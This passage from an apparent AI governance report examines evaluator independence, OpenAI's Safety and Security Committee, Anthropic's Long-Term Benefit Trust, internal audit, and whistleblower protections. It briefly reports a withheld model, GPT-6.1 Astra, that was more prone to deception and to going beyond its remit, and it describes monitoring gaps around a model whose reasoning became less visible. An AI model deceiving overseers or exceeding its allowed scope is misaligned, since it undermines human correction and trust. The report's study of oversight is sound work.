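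Anthropic's stake in Goodfire is too small to matter much. OpenAI's takeover approach is a bigger problem, because Goodfire's owners know what OpenAI might pay and could hope for another offer. Goodfire did not agree to a sale, which counts in its favour. But its managers reportedly thought they might gain more by staying independent and selling to several developers, so it would still have customers to please. This is tolerable while Goodfire mainly helps OpenAI's own researchers debug training, but we would not want it to judge whether OpenAI had crossed a threshold.

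People also move between the two sides. *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, in The Information, reports that during the talks Altman was especially interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire. Karnofsky moved in the other direction, from working with METR on safety frameworks to running Anthropic's. Such moves spread scarce expertise, and a ban would shrink an already small pool of reviewers. The danger is that someone reviews a company while hoping to work there. A waiting period before reviewers could join a company they had assessed would reduce that danger and shrink the pool less than a ban would.

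Developers' attempts to protect secrets could make reviewers more dependent on them. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes talks about having company staff observe embedded teams and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. Such a ban would keep information from reaching rivals, but it would also leave each evaluator relying on a single company for access.

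### What evaluators have asked for

Six days after Amodei's pledge to embed evaluators, an industry group published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio, all in a personal capacity. Evaluators would benefit from the access and funding that the letter requests, though this doesn't make the requests wrong. It sets five minimum conditions:

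1. Evaluators should be meaningfully independent and keep full editorial control. AI developers should not own or govern them, have other significant business with them or make any reward depend on their findings.
2. Developers should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them publish their disagreements.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They should be able to speak directly to the developer's board, and redactions should be narrow and time-limited.
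4. Evaluators should have protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding that would survive an unflattering finding.
5. Evaluators should have access equivalent to that of highly privileged employees, including candid one-to-one conversations with relevant staff.

The evidence from Gujarat supports the ban on rewards that depend on findings, since plants under the old system could make payment conditional on a favourable report. The ban isn't sufficient, because an auditor on a flat fee still wants to be hired next year. Protection from retaliation addresses this problem more directly, and it has the best support of the five. Plants in the reformed system could not dismiss an auditor for reporting bad news, whereas a bank that disliked a credit rating could go to another agency. The letter does not specify who would provide the secure funding.

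The evidence for using several evaluators is less encouraging. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, found that AAA slices rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them, although investors had paid extra for the second rating. Two reviewers who want the same client may both favor it. The engineering colleges in Gujarat provided a useful second opinion partly because the plants could not hire them. A second reviewer is therefore most useful when the developer has no say in choosing it.

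It would have helped investors if credit rating agencies had disclosed how far they adjusted ratings from their models' results. The basic modelling was already well known. METR makes its changes visible in a similar way when it keeps its original review available alongside an updated one. But disclosing a report does not make it honest. Gujarat's auditors sent their reports to the regulator, which considered them too inaccurate to use.

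Neither case tested the effect of greater access, but both suggest that access alone is not enough. Gujarat's auditors could enter the plants and take measurements, and rating analysts received detailed information about the deals. Close access may also make a reviewer less detached. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that seating auditors alongside employees was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo shares the worry but thinks auditors need access to people more than to documents, so keeping them out of the building would not easily solve the problem.

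The letter's main weakness is that, unlike Gujarat's reform, it lets the developer choose the evaluator. A company could meet all five conditions and still pick the most sympathetic qualified organisation.

### Which remedy repairs which fault?

The main proposals address different ways in which a reviewer can come to depend on a developer.

| Remedy | Fault it repairs | What can still go wrong |
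|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding | The reviewer fears losing the developer's fee | The developer still chooses the reviewer or restricts access |
| Assignment by a third party | The developer shops for a lenient reviewer | The developer obstructs the reviewer it is given |
| Rotation | Reviewer and staff grow too close | The developer chooses a lenient successor |
| Accreditation | The reviewer lacks skill or has no licence to lose | Nobody checks the accredited reviewer's work |
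| Right to publish | The developer suppresses a finding | The reviewer softens the finding before publication |

Pooled funding and outside assignment work best together. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) summarises a talk that proposed an industry pool in which "auditees can pay but not select". The Gujarat experiment supports the combination, but the researchers raised the money for its pool themselves, so it doesn't show whether companies would fund a pool reliably or try to influence whoever ran it.

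Random assignment would make little sense for AI when only a few organisations can assess a particular risk. A body separate from the developers could instead match reviewers to risks and check for conflicts of interest. Assignments should probably last several years. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer terms where a reviewer needs time to learn a client's business, as a financial auditor does. An AI developer's internal systems are at least as hard to learn.

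This also weakens the case for frequent rotation. Gujarat already had a three-year limit, which did little good while plants could choose the next auditor. Rotating individual staff within a review organisation would reduce the risk of friendships affecting judgement while keeping what the organisation had learned.

Accreditation alone has a similarly poor record. Gujarat's auditors had the required degrees and could lose their certification for false reports, but that threat had little effect until someone repeated their measurements. For AI, an accrediting body (private or a state register) could give a second team the same evidence as the first and compare their reasoning. A reviewer who expected this comparison would find it harder to overlook weak arguments, though disagreement between the teams would not prove bias.

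Developers have come closer to accepting a right to publish than any other remedy, although Reuters saw a contract that could bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Anthropic's right to approve reports by new evaluators is understandable while the two sides build trust. But it also gives a new evaluator a reason to be agreeable in its first reviews, because Anthropic decides when the evaluator can start publishing without approval.

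## Can a board hold management to a strict reading?

A board of directors can overrule executives and usually dismiss them, which no outside reviewer can do. But directors meet only occasionally and get most of their information from executives.

To hold management to a strict reading of a safety framework, directors need to hear about doubtful decisions from someone other than the people who made them. They need enough expertise to notice when test results don't support management's conclusion. They also need the power to block a single release without replacing the chief executive, and they need to keep their seats after using it. In 2023 OpenAI's board had the power to dismiss its chief executive, but it learned too little about what the company was doing and could not withstand a conflict with him.

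### What happened at OpenAI in 2023?

OpenAI was then a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit business. Its directors owed their duty to its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, rather than to investors.

OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve releases. In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without that approval, according to Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Sam Altman. Hagey reports that OpenAI's directors learned of the test from an employee rather than from Altman. If so, they knew about the skipped approval only because an employee happened to mention it.

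In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* summarises reports that he allegedly misled directors, for example by making one falsely believe that another wanted a third removed. Altman returned within five days of his dismissal, after nearly all the staff had signed a letter demanding it and Microsoft had offered to hire them. Most of the directors who had voted against him left the board.

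The dispute was about honesty towards the board, and OpenAI had not yet published its Preparedness Framework, so the episode doesn't show how directors would read a threshold. It does show the limits of the power to dismiss the chief executive. Directors with no milder option must either accept a decision they distrust or put the whole company at risk. Directors are much more likely to use a power to delay a single release.

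Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, after an investigation found that his conduct "did not mandate removal". According to a Washington Post report that Transformer cites, employees had no way to share information with the investigators confidentially. Without that, the investigators would have struggled to learn more than the board already knew.

### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI created a Safety and Security Committee of its board in May 2024. According to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, the original members included Altman and several senior staff, among them the chief scientist and the head of security. They would have been reviewing decisions they had helped make. By September Altman was no longer a member, and Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, had become chair.

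The committee's present powers come from a negotiation with two states. OpenAI had proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, as the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) recounts. The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities in their states, and both reviewed the plan. In October 2025 they accepted a version in which the nonprofit controls a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the most detailed conditions:

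- The committee belongs to the nonprofit. A contract must give it an effective right to approve the company's actions on safety and security.
- It can require safeguards and can halt a release even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it.
- Its chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. The chair may attend all of the company's board and committee meetings and receives the information that its directors regularly receive.
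- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, and may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
- OpenAI must give the attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. A San Francisco court resolves disputes about the agreement.

The committee's power to halt a release matters most when the reading of a commitment is disputed, because the committee can use it without proving that its own reading is correct. In February 2026, it could have required misalignment safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex even if OpenAI was right that its framework didn't require them.

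The committee's access to information is weaker. The chair sees what the company's directors see, but management largely decides what to show them. OpenAI's framework lets the committee require reports from management, which helps only if the committee knows what to ask for. The Safety Advisory Group, the staff body most likely to warn the committee of a problem, advises management, and management can make decisions without the group.

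The California agreement requires the company to provide the research, models and staff that the nonprofit reasonably needs for its mission. If they disagree about what is needed, the nonprofit's board decides. A determined committee could try to use this clause to get its own tests run, but the people running them would still be employees with loyalties to the company.

The two boards can also overlap heavily. Within a year of the restructuring, the nonprofit had to have only two directors, including Kolter, who were not also on the company's board. The others may help set the company's plans on one board and then judge its caution on the other. Directors who serve on both must take yearly training on their duties. We doubt this training achieves much, because the agents in the valuation experiments stayed biased even when explicitly told to be impartial.

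The memorandum also has no rule against replacing a chair who has just blocked a release, though OpenAI must notify California before it weakens the committee's authority. The attorney general can hire experts at OpenAI's expense, but only to review major transactions such as a change of control, not to get a second opinion on whether a model is safe.

### Has the committee used its power?

OpenAI made at least three decisions in 2026 that the committee could have shaped: it paused training in August, released Astra after finding it Critical, and withheld a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. As far as we can tell, OpenAI has not published a committee decision on any of them. Its explanation of the pause covers monitoring and security in detail but doesn't mention the board or the committee. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Altman himself defended the pause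 on X, writing that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities outstripped safety.

The committee also faced a hard question of interpretation that month: whether a partial pause was enough while OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical. If the committee considered it, its conclusion is not public.

Management also publicly explained the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had scored poorly on alignment tests. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to go beyond what it was supposed to do. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for a "seemingly unilateral decision" but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it.

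The committee's clearest public role in 2026 was to oversee OpenAI's review of the Hugging Face attack. It may have done much more in private, and executives may have been cautious because they expected it to object. But outsiders could not tell such a committee from one that was simply told the news afterwards. The best evidence that it can hold management to a strict reading would be a case in which management wanted to go ahead and the committee stopped it or imposed conditions.

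OpenAI could easily make such cases visible without revealing how its models work. Each safety report could state whether the committee reviewed the release, what evidence it saw and whether it required changes.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic put its independent body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, outside the board. The trustees have backgrounds in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy, and the Trust's structure is meant to keep them free of any financial interest in the company. Their main power is to elect directors. When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it planned for the trustees to choose a majority of the board within four years.

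The trustees' power to replace directors who are too deferential to management is strong but slow, and they have no general right to veto a release. Anthropic's safety policy gives them a more direct role. Anthropic must brief them regularly on training, test results and safeguards, and they receive each risk report along with staff criticism of it. They can also demand an outside review of a report.

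The Trust comes closest to having a veto when marginal risk plays a major role in Anthropic's case for going ahead, because the board and the Trust must then both approve the report. If the company judges that the industry's overall risk is high and relies even partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation.

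The approval rule is sensible, because a company can easily excuse itself by saying that others are doing it too. But if the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer conclude that the absolute risk is low, they don't need a marginal-risk argument and can approve the report themselves. The board and the Trust therefore get a vote when management admits that the danger is high, but not when it reads weak evidence as reassuring. METR found that kind of weakness in the February 2026 report.

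Timing is another problem. Directors ordinarily receive a report before any outside reviewer has commented on it, so they may settle on a view before they see independent criticism. Anthropic has said it will try to work towards completing the outside review first, and that it may require this later. Completing the review first would let directors read the company's case alongside the best objections to it, with little drawback beyond a delay.

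Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The powers that come from the safety policy are easier to change, because the board only has to consult the Trust before amending the policy. The board could therefore remove the trustees' vote on marginal risk over their objection. A board with a majority of directors elected by the Trust would probably refuse to do this, so the Trust's power to elect directors, though slow to take effect, matters more than its vote on marginal risk.

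### How common is this kind of oversight?

Google DeepMind has neither a comparable trust nor a board committee in its framework. Version 2.0 named three internal councils, including an AGI Safety Council, that would review its decisions. Version 3.0 replaced their names with the phrase "appropriate governance function". The councils may well still meet, but outsiders are now less likely to learn which body approved a decision.

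In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared twelve companies' frameworks with practices in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria. The table gives their scores for overall governance and for four parts of it that are relevant to boards.

| | Governance overall | Board risk committee | Oversight body outside the board | Internal audit | Outside audit |
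|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 25% | 75% | 25% | 75% |
| G42 | 38% | 10% or less | 0% | 25% | 90% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 90% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 10% or less | 0% | 50% | 10% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 10% or less | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The median governance score across all twelve companies was 20%. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every governance criterion would score 75%, and that gap was wider than in any other area the researchers assessed. They suggest the reason may be that companies have failed to adopt existing methods. Banks have long had risk committees and internal auditors that an AI company could copy, whereas nobody has a proven test for deceptive AI.

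The scores measure what companies have written down, not what they do. OpenAI earned 90% for the powers its board committee has on paper, and would have earned the same if the committee had never met. Naver, a South Korean internet company, also earned 90%, for a rule that its board or a risk committee makes the final decision. Anthropic's scores appear to reflect its policy before version 3.0.

OpenAI's two extreme scores reflect a framework that describes one of the strongest board committees in the industry but no internal audit. The committee can therefore reject a management decision, but it has no staff of its own to find out whether it should.

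### What would an internal audit add?

Internal auditors are employees who check whether a company's controls work. They report to the board rather than to the managers they check. To protect that independence, the board or its audit committee should have the final say over the chief auditor's appointment, pay and dismissal.

At an AI developer, an auditor might start with a decision that a model had not crossed a threshold. The auditor would collect the original test results, the early drafts of the assessment and any objections from staff, and compare them with the framework as it stood that day. The committee would then learn whether management had left out inconvenient results, changed the standard partway through the assessment or overruled the people who ran the tests. The auditor could also sample decisions the company never announced, which outside critics cannot do.

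OpenAI may need this more than its formal structure suggests. A former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were so siloed that "I could never really tell what we had promised" or whether the company had kept its promises. One person's complaint from 2025 is limited evidence, but if someone inside the company couldn't tell, a director who attends occasional meetings would have little chance of finding out.

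Anthropic has parts of such a system. It promises regular internal reviews of how it carries out its policy, but doesn't specify who conducts them. The board receives quarterly updates on reports of possible noncompliance, and there must be a way for a complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer to reach a director. But the officer both interprets the policy and helps approve releases under it. An auditor should only challenge decisions, and Stelling and colleagues found it unclear whether the officer's role is to challenge them or make them.

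Internal auditors work for the company and may own its shares, so they are open to the same bias as other staff. They may also lack the expertise to question a test of a model's biological weapons risk, and so check only whether the right people signed the right forms. Stelling and colleagues make this point about G42, whose internal audits check compliance with its policy rather than whether its safeguards work. We would therefore use internal audit to find the evidence and outside specialists to judge the hardest parts of it.

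### What does the law require of directors?

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations. Under a line of cases that began with *Caremark* in 1996, directors of a Delaware company breach their duties if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system that brings serious risks to the board's attention, or if they have such a system and knowingly ignore its warnings.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) applied this duty to safety. It concerned Blue Bell Creameries, an ice-cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. According to the complaint, managers had received positive tests for listeria, but no rule required them to tell the board, and the board had no food safety committee. Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder's lawsuit proceed because food safety was central to the company's business and the alleged facts suggested that the board had made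 no effort to monitor it.

A court could well treat catastrophic misuse as equally central to a company that sells powerful AI models. A board that never asked about capability thresholds would then be at serious legal risk. But the duty is easy to satisfy. Directors who set up a committee, receive regular reports and accept management's reading in good faith would almost certainly be safe from liability, even if that reading was generous and wrong. The law therefore gives boards a strong reason to make sure bad news reaches them, but much less reason to interpret it strictly.

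Shareholders, who usually bring these lawsuits on the company's behalf, may have profited from the generous reading. OpenAI's nonprofit has no shareholders, so the Delaware Department of Justice represents its beneficiaries, in theory all of humanity.

The rule that OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission on safety questions goes further than the ordinary duty, because it stops them from defending a release by pointing to revenue. They can still defend it by pointing to its benefits to users, or to the danger of letting a less careful rival lead. Both arguments fit a mission to benefit humanity, and both justify a self-serving reading more persuasively than revenue does. A director who wants the release for other reasons may also sincerely believe them.

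### Does profit pressure wear these structures down?

Critics of unusual governance structures argue that they fail gradually. An AI developer needs investors, staff and customers, most of whom benefit when it grows. Directors suffer for it each time they resist, so they either learn not to or are replaced by people who see no need to resist. Eventually the company asks to drop the structure.

OpenAI's history fits this argument. In 2023 its nonprofit board used its greatest power and fired the chief executive, but he was reinstated within days. That episode led the company to try to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*, and the first plan would have ended the nonprofit's control. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the control the nonprofit kept is "illusory",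 because there is no evidence that it ever imposed its values on the business.

The reply is that the erosion stopped and partly reversed. The campaign group Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI originally proposed a separate nonprofit devoted to philanthropy, with no explicit connection to AI safety. Under the final agreement, a safety committee can halt releases, and a state official is warned if OpenAI tries to weaken it. Anthropic expanded its Trust's powers in April 2026, even though growth gave it strong reason to do the opposite. Weissman's point is also weaker than it sounds, because the board did try to impose its judgement in 2023, and a nonprofit that agreed with management would not have needed to impose anything.

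We find the critics more convincing about structures that only their own directors defend. OpenAI's structure survived largely because two attorneys general, who did not need the company's money or goodwill, had legal standing to object. The attorneys general are better placed to protect the committee's existence than to make it use its powers. A state could prove fairly easily that OpenAI had abolished the committee or cut its authority without notice, but it would find it much harder to prove that the directors had agreed too readily. A board can also become more agreeable with each appointment without breaking any of the conditions.

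## What can employees see, say and stop?

Directors at an AI developer mostly learn what management chooses to tell them. Employees run the tests, write the drafts and argue about the wording, so they are the most likely to notice when the company stretches the meaning of a safety commitment, but they have much less control over what the company then does.

### Why staff notice, and why they may keep quiet

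OpenAI defended its release of GPT-5.3-Codex partly by explaining what it had always meant by the disputed words in its framework. Outsiders could not check this explanation, but the employees who drafted the framework's table could, as could anyone who had kept an early version. Staff can also see evidence that never gets into a safety report, such as a dropped test or an objection that a manager overruled.

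Not every employee sees this much, especially where safety work is as siloed as a former OpenAI employee described. The people who see the most have often helped make the judgement, which exposes them to the same unintended bias as their managers. The best witness is probably someone who knows the evidence but did not help make the judgement.

An employee who disagrees with the company's reading of a commitment has several reasons to keep quiet. Employees who own shares may lose money if a release is delayed, and they may worry about losing the shares. Transformer reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, said he gave up equity so that he could criticise the company. Confidentiality agreements often cover the evidence needed to prove a complaint. Loyalty may also keep employees quiet, because objecting to a reading usually means criticising a colleague's honest work.

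Belief in the mission may be the hardest of these barriers to speaking up to overcome. An employee who thinks their company is more careful than its rivals can conclude that a public complaint would only help those rivals. Sometimes that will be true, so it is easy to use as an excuse for staying quiet when it isn't.

### Who uncovers corporate fraud?

The best evidence on whether insiders speak up comes from other industries. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news items per case to find out who first exposed it. They then set aside the cases that companies' own boards or managers had revealed, which left 152.

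| Who brought the fraud to light | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | about 14% |
| The press | 13% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | 7% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Plaintiffs' lawyers | 3% |

Employees uncovered more frauds than any other group, and more than twice as many as the Securities and Exchange Commission, whose job includes protecting investors from fraud. Their true share may be higher, because some journalists may have had secret tips from insiders. Weighting the cases by fines and settlements raises the press's share to 24%.

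Financial rewards made a large difference to whether employees exposed fraud. In the United States, people who expose fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of the money the government recovers. Claims for these rewards are especially common in healthcare, where employees uncovered 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. The successful claimants in the sample collected an average of $46.7 million.

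In 45% of the employee cases, the person who spoke up did not give their name. Of those who did, 82% said that the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their job. These employees had decided that speaking was worth the risk, so those who stayed silent may have faced even worse prospects. Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client around that time, compared with about 15% of auditors at fraudulent companies who had not exposed one.

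As with fraud, the evidence of a strained reading of a safety framework is inside the company. But fraud usually involves a false statement that someone can compare with the records. An employee who objects to a reading may only be able to say that colleagues weighed the evidence badly, which a journalist would find hard to confirm. There is also no stolen money to recover and share with the employee.

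The fraud cases that Dyck and colleagues studied differ less from a doubtful reading of a safety commitment than they first appear to. Companies almost always settled these cases without admitting wrongdoing, so the researchers could not tell deliberate fraud from gross negligence or honest mistakes. The study supports the view that insiders find things official monitors miss. It can't be used to estimate how often AI staff would report a doubtful reading, and it leaves out every fraud that nobody discovered.

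### Raising a concern inside the company

Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches of its safety policy anonymously and read unredacted risk reports, so they can compare the company's argument with evidence that the public never sees. An employee who disagrees with the Responsible Scaling Officer's own interpretation is in a more awkward position, so it is important that staff can also report separately to a director. However, an interpretation the officer has approved may not count as a breach.

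OpenAI's Preparedness Framework refers employees to the company's Raising Concerns Policy for possible violations and for concerns about how OpenAI implements the framework. That wording is broad enough to cover a dispute over what a commitment means, but the company still decides what to do about the concern.

Months before the attack on Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees reportedly warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter from twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives that gives this account, drawing on reporting by the New York Times.

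In August, OpenAI admitted that its monitoring had gaps, which is consistent with the warning. By late October the company had new monitors, and when it replayed the attack, they flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. The new monitors may be better than anything OpenAI could have used in the spring, and the account of the warning is third-hand. If that account is accurate, staff identified the right weakness in time and management overruled them because of the release schedule. Nothing in the internal process required executives to explain that choice to the board.

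### Leaving, and signing letters

Employees can speak more easily after they resign, though they may still have confidentiality duties. Jan Leike, who jointly led OpenAI's Superalignment team, left the company in May 2024. The team worked on controlling AI far more capable than today's, and OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's computing power. According to Transformer, Leike said that the team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had become a lower priority than "shiny products".

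Only an insider could offer this kind of evidence, because outsiders could hardly have checked how much computing the team received. OpenAI still closed the team that week and moved its work into other research groups. When someone resigns, the company also loses a person who knows where the problems are, and that person's knowledge soon goes out of date.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 got a bigger response. He warned publicly that some AI researchers believed their products had a meaningful chance of wiping out humanity. Soon afterwards, Amodei and Altman endorsed "pacing", or slowing the development of the most advanced AI so that safety work can keep up. Coxon deserves some of the credit, as do METR's report on the Hugging Face attack and a staff letter from July. His warning was about AI in general and did not challenge a particular reading of Anthropic's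 policy.

Open letters spread the risk of speaking out over many people. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to drop agreements that prevented criticism and to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked for protection for people who went public after other routes had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law wouldn't help enough because it focuses on illegal conduct, and many AI risks were not yet regulated.

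The July 2026 letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, had many more signatures. Its signers asked the US government to pace AI development. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Jasmine Wang, then a researcher at OpenAI, counted 1,386 signatures, including her own, and guessed that the signers made up 8% to 10% of all staff at the leading AI developers.

When that many employees sign a letter, they are hard to punish, but they can only ask for something that a thousand people already understand and support. Few would sign a letter about whether a browser and an operating system count as "many" hardened systems. Only a few employees know the evidence behind such a decision, and they usually can't publish it without breaking their confidentiality agreements.

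Staff have far more power when they threaten to leave together. In 2023, 95% of OpenAI's employees signed the letter that brought Altman back and demanded that the board resign. No outside reviewer has had comparable influence over an AI developer. But the employees used their influence against the board, whose job was to restrain management. Several people known for their safety concerns, including Leike and Kokotajlo, appear not to have signed, though Leike also called on the board to resign.

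The staff had respectable reasons for signing. The board had explained little, and the company might have collapsed. They also had jobs and often a financial stake to protect. In many disputes over a release, those interests would favor going ahead, so a mass threat is more likely to speed up a release than to delay it. A small team of specialists might have some leverage if the company could not complete an assessment without them. But OpenAI closed its Superalignment team, and later its Preparedness team, which suggests that this leverage is limited.

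### Why did OpenAI dismiss three safety researchers?

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on AI safety. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. A week later the three published a letter to OpenAI's board and safety bodies, and OpenAI defended the dismissals the next day.

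Korbak said OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced by The Indian Express. Balesni said the company told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said the stated reason was her access to an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked, and that she had opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive immediately.

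The three safety researchers OpenAI fired deny sharing confidential information outside the company. Korbak believed the real reason was his complaint that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its AI agents' reasoning. Balesni believed the three had put safety ahead of the company's near-term interests, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

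OpenAI says an investigation found that the researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information. In its statement, which Financial Express printed in full, the company refers to "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" and says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, OpenAI also said that the three had broken policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI has not publicly identified the information or the additional breach.

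Neither side disputes that the researchers had openly raised safety concerns or that Korbak's job included working with METR. OpenAI also endorsed the letter's three recommendations, which were to bring in outside assessors as promised, ensure advanced models can still be monitored, and protect open discussion with the wider safety field.

*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a later Wall Street Journal investigation carried in Hindustan Times, added the most detail. On 1 September, The Information reported that a new technique in Astra made the model more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set messages to disappear in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research.

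Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information. METR had hired him as a contractor to help analyse the records of the Hugging Face attack, so Korbak had an obvious professional reason to speak to him. Balesni said he had permission to discuss a proposal with Greenblatt and had removed company secrets before sharing it. Under the proposal, companies would avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning. Balesni had also discussed it with a board member and a senior executive.

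OpenAI told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. It also said it had no problem with Wang's email access in itself. Those answers narrow the dispute but leave the central allegation unexplained.

OpenAI had a legitimate interest in finding the leak. Even Anthropic, which is more open with METR, normally withholds model architecture from it. Disappearing messages also destroy evidence that could have cleared the researchers or confirmed the company's suspicions, although Korbak called them a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. OpenAI was already worried about spying. Weeks earlier, police had arrested a man accused of bugging its meeting rooms, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. After the Journal's report, Balesni himself said that tired and paranoid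 people might have run the investigation badly.

The researchers' suspicions are reasonable too. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 over an alleged leak, and he says he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document. The company has now twice removed safety staff over information that outsiders can't examine. The public evidence is consistent with retaliation, a real breach, a clumsy leak inquiry or some mix of these.

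The effect on other employees doesn't depend much on which explanation is right. Korbak said former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties or raise concerns. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that Wang worried staff would be too afraid to tell auditors what was happening. Both have an interest in saying so, but an employee who doesn't know what the three did wrong cannot easily avoid doing the same. Fear among staff could also weaken outside review, because reviewers often need staff to tell them which decisions to examine.

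The letter asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. This would take the company little effort and reveal nothing about the dismissals. The rule on unapproved employees in OpenAI's November agreement with Apollo is at least clear, but it would discourage an employee who is concerned about the company itself.

### Does the law protect someone who disputes a reading?

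California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) gives AI staff their most specific legal protection. It builds on an older state law that protects employees in every industry who report suspected illegality. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, so breaking one can now be illegal. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that an employee who reports such a breach is reporting a violation of law.

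The employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that a violation has occurred, which helps when the text is ambiguous. For example, if an OpenAI employee had told the state attorney general that the framework required misalignment safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, the wording supported that view well enough that the employee would have had a good claim to protection, even if a court later accepted OpenAI's reading.

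Employees have much weaker protection if they think a reading of a commitment is permissible but unwise, or that it follows the wording but defeats the purpose. SB 53 then protects a report only if it reveals a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. This protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and it is unclear exactly who that includes.

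| What the employee reports | Whom SB 53 and the older law protect |
|---|---|
| The company broke its own framework | Any employee with reasonable cause to believe it |
| The company misled the public about its framework or risks | Any employee with reasonable cause to believe it, though the company may have acted lawfully if its statement was reasonable and in good faith |
| A specific catastrophic danger, without a breach of law | Employees with responsibility for serious safety incidents |
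| A generous but permissible reading, without evidence of such a danger | Nobody |

The last row covers many of the hardest disputes. Because Anthropic's own determination triggers its automated-research threshold, an employee who thinks that determination is badly wrong may struggle to show that the company broke its policy. Changing the policy's text is not in itself a breach, although a company must publish a justification for a material change. A sincere but self-serving judgement is therefore harder to report safely than a dishonest one.

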